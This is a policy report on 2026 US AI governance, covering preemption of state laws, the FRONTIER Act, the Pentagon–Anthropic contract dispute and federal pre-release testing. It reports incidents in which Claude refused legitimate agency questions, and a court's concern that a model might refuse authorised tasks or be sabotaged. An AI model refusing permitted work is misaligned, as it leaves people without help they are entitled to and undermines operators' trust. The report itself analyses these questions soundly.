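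The task force no longer exists separately. Attorney General Todd Blanche created a Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October 2026, "super intelligence" being the administration's new official term for AI. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the new group took over the old one's staff and open matters. Trump had made challenging state laws the old task force's "sole responsibility", whereas the new one mainly coordinates cases against criminals and foreign governments that misuse AI. The new task force also coordinates the Justice Department's civil lawsuits on AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), so it could still sue a state.

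### The FTC's proposed statement

The FTC missed its March deadline and published a proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026, after a 2–0 vote. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC (2026) reasoned that users expect an AI system to be objective and accurate, and that a company may deceive them if it secretly distorts the system's answers for ideological purposes. It argued that a state law like Colorado's appears to force companies into such distortions, and that federal law displaces such a law "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

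The argument has a gap between its second and third steps. The deception lies in hiding the change from users, so a company that adjusts a model to comply with state law and tells its users would seem able to obey both laws, leaving no direct conflict. It is also unclear whether preventing a hiring system from discriminating makes its output false, since a recommendation about whom to interview is not a statement of fact.

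The digital rights group EFF, writing with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future, argued that the FTC cannot use Section 5 to displace state AI laws that Congress has left in place (EFF, 2026). The groups also argued that letting the agency decide which AI outputs are accurate enough would violate the First Amendment. EPIC (2026) added that the FTC had not shown how obeying a consumer protection law could deceive anyone.

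Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already replaced the Act when the FTC used it as its main example. The comment period ended on 31 July, and the statement was still a proposal at the end of November. Even a final version would probably have little effect on the three frontier laws, which require companies to publish plans and report incidents but don't require models to give particular answers. The FCC's disclosure standard would have matched those laws more closely.

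### The FRONTIER Act

Only Congress could clearly settle whether federal policy would override state AI laws. The most serious bill was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. It would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but left them free to regulate how people use those models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

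Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft offered federal duties in exchange, but critics still considered it a bad trade. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the existing floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would use the clause to challenge state laws in court. Their concern about the wording was reasonable, because developers could argue that many rules on the use of AI also regulate its development. For example, a requirement that a hiring system pass a bias test affects how a company trains it.

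The two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold from EO 14110 and the state laws, but divides developers by how much they spend as well as by revenue. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives these tiers, each of which also carries the duties of the tiers above it in the table:

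| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold | Publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; have a yearly compliance audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
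| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation to assess its safeguards continuously |

The spending test fixes much of the weakness in the state laws' revenue threshold, but a start-up that spends heavily would still not count as large unless it had $50 million in revenue.

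Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company could not comply by following a weak plan of its own. The Under Secretary could raise the computation threshold but, according to the summary, could not lower it as training methods improve, which is a weakness.

The verification organisations would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, whereas Illinois's auditors will check only whether a company follows the law and its own plan. The risk-benefit standard could be lenient, because a company can claim enormous benefits for a general-purpose model and there is no agreed way to weigh them against a small chance of mass deaths.

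A verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Neither EO 14110 nor the three state laws gave an official this power.

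The penalties are also larger. Each violation of an emergency order could cost $10 million per day, and most other violations could cost up to $1 million per day. A company that ignored its framework for 30 days could face a $30 million penalty for one violation, compared with $1 million in California. State attorneys general could enforce these duties themselves.

Section 9(b), the preemption provision, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could keep laws of general application, rules for businesses and people that use AI, protections for minors, and rules for their own purchases.

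The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers existing laws, but Trahan's office said it was aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California's whistleblower protections might survive because they fall outside the three areas. The summary of the July bill doesn't mention a three-year limit like the one in the June draft, so the preemption may have been meant to be permanent.

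The House sent the bill to two committees on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action since. If the bill is not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will expire and have to be reintroduced.

On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline that would replace Section 9(b) with "floor preemption", under which federal law would displace only weaker state rules. If Congress gave developers seven days to report an incident, the federal deadline would replace California's 15-day deadline, but New York and Illinois could keep their 72-hour deadlines. The July version would have displaced all three state deadlines.

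A floor is easy to apply to a deadline but harder to apply where two rules differ in kind. A court might struggle to decide whether Illinois's yearly audit is stricter than continuous assessment by a federally licensed organisation. The answer could also depend on whether the court compares whole laws or individual provisions. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it was not clear who would decide. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was also adding rules for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

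### The arguments over one national rule

Industry groups argue that companies cannot reasonably follow 50 different sets of AI rules. Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. At a Washington panel on 1 December, he gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they can use to do so. He said that different legal definitions of AI products create uncertainty and that smaller businesses suffer most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

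These costs are real, but Schruers's examples come from other kinds of law. The three frontier laws are nearly uniform and rarely affect small businesses. His argument is more convincing about the future, because other states could pass frontier laws that differ more than these do.

CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Its chief economist produced the figure in November 2025, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that it rests on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so most of the projected savings would disappear if state laws slowed adoption only slightly. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it cannot show what the frontier laws cost.

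Fiefia, who was on the same panel, replied that states had acted because Congress had not, and that Congress could learn from their experiments. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of the preemption period in the June draft. But he conceded much of the case for a federal frontier law by saying that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He mainly wanted states to keep their authority over matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. The July bill expressly protects only some of these, though fraud laws would normally count as laws of general application.

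EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them, leaving courts to settle direct conflicts in the ordinary way, without a special clause. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general went further and asked Congress to prohibit preemption of state AI laws. They also called for federal safety testing and incident reporting, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

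Much of this disagreement depends on how strong the federal law would be and how often Congress would update it. If Congress passed the duties in the July bill, the public would lose little from the end of three similar state laws and would gain an official who could stop a dangerous model. But Congress rarely revises technology laws quickly, and states could not fill a gap that appeared five years later in any of the three areas. A federal floor would avoid this problem but give companies less of the uniformity they want. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argued that preemption would need support from both parties, even with all three branches of government involved.

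Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. Schruers expected some movement but doubted that any legislation would be comprehensive. Unless a court intervenes, New York's and Illinois's laws will take effect first.

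## Safety terms in federal contracts with AI companies, 2025 to 2026

By December 2026 Congress had set no rules for frontier developers, and the new state laws mostly did not cover the government's own use of AI. A purchase contract can limit that use. If a company sells an agency a model on the condition that it not be used for a certain purpose, the condition binds the agency even if no executive order mentions the subject, and a new president cannot revoke it by signing an order.

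In 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded that its AI suppliers give up the safety terms in their contracts. Anthropic refused to drop two of its terms, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

### Where a contract holds its safety conditions

Suppliers usually put their conditions in a usage policy, which lists what customers agree not to do with the product. The Defense Department used Anthropic's model, Claude, through the platforms of partner companies that had agreed to Anthropic's policy. Judge Rita Lin described the policy's terms in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's policy for defence work was looser than its policy for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence,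 offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means using weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two limits. It could not read the department's prompts or see directly how officials used the model, so it might never have learned of a violation. But a model trained to refuse certain requests may refuse them whatever the contract says, and that possibility later became important in court.

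An agency can add its own clauses, such as the testing rights that OMB's April 2025 purchasing memorandum requires for high-impact systems. It also decides whether a product is secure enough to handle its data. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025, the department and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government, approved Claude for sensitive unclassified work. The department and its cloud providers also test each new Claude model before approving it for operations. These checks can find a security flaw or an unreliable model, but they don't restrict what officials do with a model that passes.

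### The purchases of 2025

The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed an agreement with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Each agreement capped payments at $200 million. The office wanted the companies to develop military and administrative uses of their most capable models, including agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years.

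The department did not object to the companies' usage policies at this stage. OpenAI announced that all work under its agreement had to follow OpenAI's policies, and Anthropic's two limits stayed in force. The department had not identified any supply-chain risk from Anthropic before the dispute.

GSA meanwhile negotiated government-wide deals at token prices. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products for a dollar in August 2025, and Google and xAI soon charged less. Anthropic's deal covered Congress and the courts as well as civilian agencies. The companies presumably hoped to win paying customers later, which gave them a reason not to contest the government's terms.

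### The demand for any lawful use

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let officials and contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

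Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency can buy commercial data on people's movements, and a model could easily combine it with other records into a profile of each person. He also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for weapons decisions in which a mistake could kill people. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

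The two sides met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, the statute behind Biden's reporting duty, to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that national security depends on it.

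Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

Agencies acted quickly, and GSA's six-month-old agreement with Anthropic did not slow them. GSA suspended Claude on its shared platform for agencies, the Treasury stopped using it, and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency issued stop-work orders.

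### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and that week his chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, Hegseth had relied on two statutes, which the company had to challenge in different courts.

The first, section 3252 of Title 10, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. Lin temporarily blocked this designation on 26 March and ruled against it on 27 August. The department's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the department did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not access, change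 or shut down a model once the department had installed it.

The department then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version instead. Lin found this hard to believe. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here". Officials were also discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, and news reports in April said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

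The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The court also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers, because section 3252 does not let him forbid contractors to do unrelated business with a company. MeriTalk noted that Lin left the department free to lawfully choose a different supplier.

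The government's lawyers had already backed away from Hegseth's broadest claim. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, they told Lin that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department. A contractor could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system.

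The second statute, section 4713 of Title 41, comes from a 2018 law on supply-chain security in federal purchasing. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend this designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military purchases during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

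On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. The majority accepted the company's "noble intentions", but held that the risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported.

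According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), two incidents persuaded the majority. Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had claimed that its terms ruled out a military operation then under consideration. Lin had considered what seem to be the same two incidents and given them little weight. In the first, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the second, an unnamed executive had questioned an operation in a conversation with another supplier, and Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection.

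The incidents show that a model can refuse legitimate government work, which could be deadly in combat. They are much weaker evidence that Anthropic would secretly sabotage a system. The majority did not need to find that it would, because it read section 4713 as requiring no bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

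The majority's reasoning could apply to other suppliers, because an agency worried about unpredictable refusals would have some reason to worry about every large language model it buys. At the May hearing Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined Katsas, called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the department conceded in Lin's court that Claude was technically no riskier than any other model of its kind.

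| | Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 designation |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Free speech and due process claims | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost |
| Latest ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026 |
| Practical effect | The government may not enforce the designation or Trump's order to agencies | The department may remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their defence work |

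The courts' readings of the two statutes can both be right, and Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The courts' constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile because both concerned the same events.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive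 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

As far as is known, the court had not ruled by early December. The Defense Department can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work for now, while civilian agencies can still use it.

### What OpenAI and other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department within hours of the break with Anthropic. The contract wording it published let the department use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy required human control. OpenAI soon added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. xAI had already accepted the department's lawful-use standard. Google faced the same demand because Hegseth's January memo covered every AI contract.

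OpenAI later described its limits more strongly. In principles published on 8 July, it said its defence contracts allowed "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" and no use for mass domestic surveillance or high-stakes automated decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the statement.

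On that description, OpenAI kept both of the limits that Anthropic had lost its business over and added a third, but the contract wording is weaker. It bans autonomous weapons only where policy requires human control, so the ban lasts only as long as that policy does, and in June 2026 Trump told the department to update its directive on such weapons. Hegseth probably accepted OpenAI's terms because they left the department to decide what the rules required, whereas Anthropic's limits would have applied even if the department changed its rules.

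In a memo to staff that leaked to the press, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He had a commercial interest in saying so, but the published wording on weapons supports part of his criticism. OpenAI's limits may still be useful in practice if its engineers can notice a violation and its managers are willing to object.

Some OpenAI and Google employees, writing in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists that brief and another from four technology trade associations, including CCIA. Contractors had reason to worry regardless of their views on autonomous weapons, because the department might later use the same power against them.

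### The General Services Administration's clause

In March 2026, soon after the break with Anthropic, GSA proposed a standard AI clause for the contracts through which agencies buy commercial products. The clause would require suppliers to provide American AI and license it for any lawful government purpose, and would bar them from training models on government data.

The March draft of the clause, which was not binding, would extend Hegseth's demand to civilian agencies and remove suppliers' limits on how the government uses their models. The risks are different at civilian agencies. A benefits office does not direct weapons, but it might want to use a model for decisions that the developer considers it too unreliable to make. The clause would also strengthen the government's protection against its suppliers. Its ban on training would protect the public as well, because agencies hold tax,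 health and immigration records that people cannot refuse to provide.

### Who should set the limits

The department argues that the elected government, not Anthropic, should make military decisions. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives", and accused the company of seeking a veto over military operations. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits.

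This argument is serious because soldiers cannot wait for a company's approval during an attack, and different suppliers might set different limits for reasons they never make public. A company's owners could also change its values. The department is entitled to buy from someone else if it finds a condition unacceptable, as even Lin agreed.

Amodei replied on 26 February that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. His two limits were partly a manufacturer's judgment about what its product could safely do. An aircraft maker can similarly decline to certify a plane for a manoeuvre without claiming authority over military operations. The limit on surveillance is harder to defend this way because it also reflects a view about what the law should forbid.

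Requiring uses to be "lawful" also settles less than Hegseth suggested. Congress, which is elected too, has passed no statute on most of these uses of AI, so in practice the limits come largely from policies that the executive branch writes for itself. Both companies' positions suggest that legislation would be better. Amodei complained that the law had not caught up with AI, and OpenAI says it supports statutes on the highest-risk military uses.

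A think tank aligned with Trump backed the Pentagon, urging the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case and pointing to Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Former national security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, and a group of Catholic theologians backed Anthropic (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

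### How well contracts preserved the commitments

Anthropic's limits were more durable than the reporting duty in EO 14110. They outlasted the change of president by more than a year because nobody in the new administration challenged them until autumn 2025. Neither side could rewrite an existing contract alone, but the department had much more bargaining power. It could withhold new work such as GenAI.mil and, as it turned out, threaten a company's business with other customers. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the value of its $200 million agreement.

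Suppliers can also weaken their own terms. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations without any public process, and nothing obliges a company to keep its usage policy.

The public can see very little of these contract terms. The best evidence comes from the lawsuits, in which the government had to hand over emails and draft contract language. If Anthropic had quietly agreed, outsiders might have known only that the department had a new contract. Congress may also find it harder to get information, because in November 2026 Trump told federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests for information about their work and to coordinate with it, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*.

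A supplier's conditions end when its contract does. The government still needs a model, and if the old one came with a ban on autonomous weapons, it can choose a replacement without that ban. One of Anthropic's partners, for instance, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Even during a phase-out, a supplier has to trust the customer, because Anthropic cannot shut down a copy of Claude that the department has already installed.

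## Federal testing of models before release, January to August 2026

In January 2026 the White House showed little interest in testing more AI models. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that CAISI, the testing centre at NIST, should focus on "what NIST is really good at", by which he meant technical standards. In May CAISI announced that it would test three more companies' models before release. On 2 June Trump signed an order seeking early access to models with advanced hacking abilities, and ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models.

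### Mythos and the change of policy

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The model could quickly find and exploit flaws, some of them decades old, in widely used software. Anthropic gave it only to a small group of companies that could look for weaknesses before attackers did. According to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*, the model easily found flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and in the core of Linux, which runs many of the world's servers.

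Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) relayed a CNBC report that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google's parent company and two security firms a week before the announcement. TheWrap traced Vance's concern to a White House briefing on Mythos. Vance, who had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris fourteen months earlier, told the executives, "We all need to work together on this."

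On the day Anthropic announced the model, Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank executives to the Treasury to make sure they were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, also met Anthropic's Dario Amodei that month. The White House said they discussed "shared approaches and protocols" and that it would hold similar talks with other AI companies (Arab News' *White House and Anthropic CEO discuss working together*).

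Much of this comes from unnamed sources. The best on-the-record evidence is an interview that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, gave to Fox Business on 6 May. He said the White House was studying an order that would have developers release risky models only after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (the FDA must approve medicines before sale). He called Mythos "the first of them" and thought the testing would probably extend to all AI companies. A Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal described Mythos as speeding up policy work already under way, so the model was probably not the only cause.

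The administration was also pressing to give federal agencies access to Mythos so they could test their own systems, even while the Defense Department was removing Anthropic's products. An agency that gets a model with strong hacking skills a month before everyone else can find and fix its own weaknesses first. This may be why early access appealed to officials who had treated Biden's reporting requirement as a burden on industry. It would also explain why the June order covered only cyber capabilities and left out biological weapons and loss of control.

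### The testing agreements of 5 May

CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center said it would test the companies' models before and after release and do research with them. It had also renegotiated AISI's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the AI Action Plan and the mission Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI in 2025. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

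Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. If a model refuses to write an attack program, testers cannot measure how good the program would have been. Testing without safeguards lets them measure what an attacker could get by stealing the weights or finding a jailbreak. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

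NIST did not publish the agreements or a list of the evaluations. CAISI's public reports on Chinese models can account for only a few of the 40. The total does not show how many evaluations took place before release, how long the testers had, or whether any developer changed a model because of the results.

CAISI's changes to the 2024 agreements are also unclear. MeriTalk reported only that the new terms reflected the Trump administration's priorities. AISI had agreed with both companies to research ways of reducing risks as well as measuring them, and outsiders cannot tell whether the agreements still include research on reducing risks. Later in 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the Commerce Department had removed a section of its website about the three new agreements in May, without explanation.

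Five of the leading American developers now had testing agreements, up from two when Trump took office. His administration had expanded a Biden programme, even though it had ended the reporting duty. But like the 2024 agreements, the new ones were voluntary and apparently gave CAISI no power to delay a release.

### The order of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign an order in May but postponed the signing. Politico published a leaked draft on 22 May, and *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) found the signed version nearly identical. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identified two notable differences. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some in the industry wanted 14, and Trump settled on 30. He also added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult.

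Much of Executive Order 14409 is about defending computer networks. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, had the same deadline to issue directives to speed up the defence of civilian agencies. CISA was also to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including advanced models where appropriate. The Attorney General was to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

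Section 3 contains the plan for testing. It gave the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The three agencies develop a classified benchmark that measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks.
2. Officials set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA director makes the determination after consulting other officials.
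3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

News reports often left out part of the fourth step. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), for example, described access up to 30 days before public release. Trump counted the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, so public release could come considerably more than 30 days after access began if the partners had the model for a while first.

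Section 3(a) leaves the NSA director's role slightly ambiguous. Read literally, "such a determination" means the decision on where to set the threshold. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, read it as also covering the designation of individual models. Their reading is more practical, since somebody has to apply the threshold.

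CAISI, the government's most experienced tester of commercial models, has no role of its own in the order. Trump told the three lead agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, so CAISI could contribute that way. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that some officials thought Trump had assigned a new group to do CAISI's existing work. The NSA has expertise that CAISI lacks, because NSA staff conduct real cyberattacks and defend against them. The Treasury's leading role is harder to explain by expertise, but Bessent had been prominent in the response to Mythos.

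The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written by Congress's policy analysts, noted that Trump had not defined a covered frontier model or provided new money, and that the Treasury had not specifically asked Congress to fund the clearinghouse in fiscal 2027. It added that thirty days might be too short to find some risks and that major developers could decline to take part. The agencies would also collect sensitive information about models and software flaws, which would make them a target for hackers.

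### Whether the order rules out licensing

In section 3(c) Trump wrote that nothing in the section authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* took this as an explicit rejection of the "FDA for AI" that some officials had publicly discussed. The provision was certainly a retreat from Hassett's comparison with drug approval.

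But the clause covers only section 3. It stops the three agencies from citing Trump's order as authority to require a licence, though the Commerce Department could still require one under an existing statute, and soon did.

Lawyers also doubted that developers would feel free to refuse. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the process "voluntary in form." It also described the process as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before deployment, but CAISI's agreements show that this is wrong. Levi and colleagues noted that the order contains no penalties, but thought companies that stayed out might find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or become trusted partners. Developers had reason to take these disadvantages seriously, because the Defense Department had just punished Anthropic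 for refusing its terms.

### The two orders compared

The new process has only a limited resemblance to Biden's, although PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) described it as closely mirroring the one he had made mandatory.

| | EO 14110, October 2023 | EO 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Advanced cyber capabilities on a classified benchmark |
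| Dangers | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; evasion of human control | Hacking |
| Legal force | Mandatory reports, citing the Defense Production Act; no approval needed for release | Voluntary; no penalty and no approval needed under the order |
| Information supplied | Training plans, protection of model weights and the company's own red-team results | Access to the model itself |
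| Timing | From the planning of a training run | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Recipient | Commerce Department | Federal government, in a process designed by the Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| Publicity | Public threshold; reports for officials only | Classified benchmark and threshold; unpublished framework |

Biden required developers to describe their models and tests, whereas Trump asked them for the models themselves, which are much better evidence. Trump's threshold also depends directly on how dangerous a model is, so a small model that is very good at hacking could meet it.

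The benchmark cannot replace the advance notice of training runs that Biden had required, because nobody can score a model before it exists. Under Trump's order, officials generally need a developer's cooperation to find out whether an unreleased model qualifies, and a developer that does not want to know can choose not to ask.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the week of 8 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with additional safeguards. On 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce Department that made it withdraw Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. The federal agencies behind this suspension did not act under the order of 2 June.

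The letter, which Lutnick signed, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to the models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

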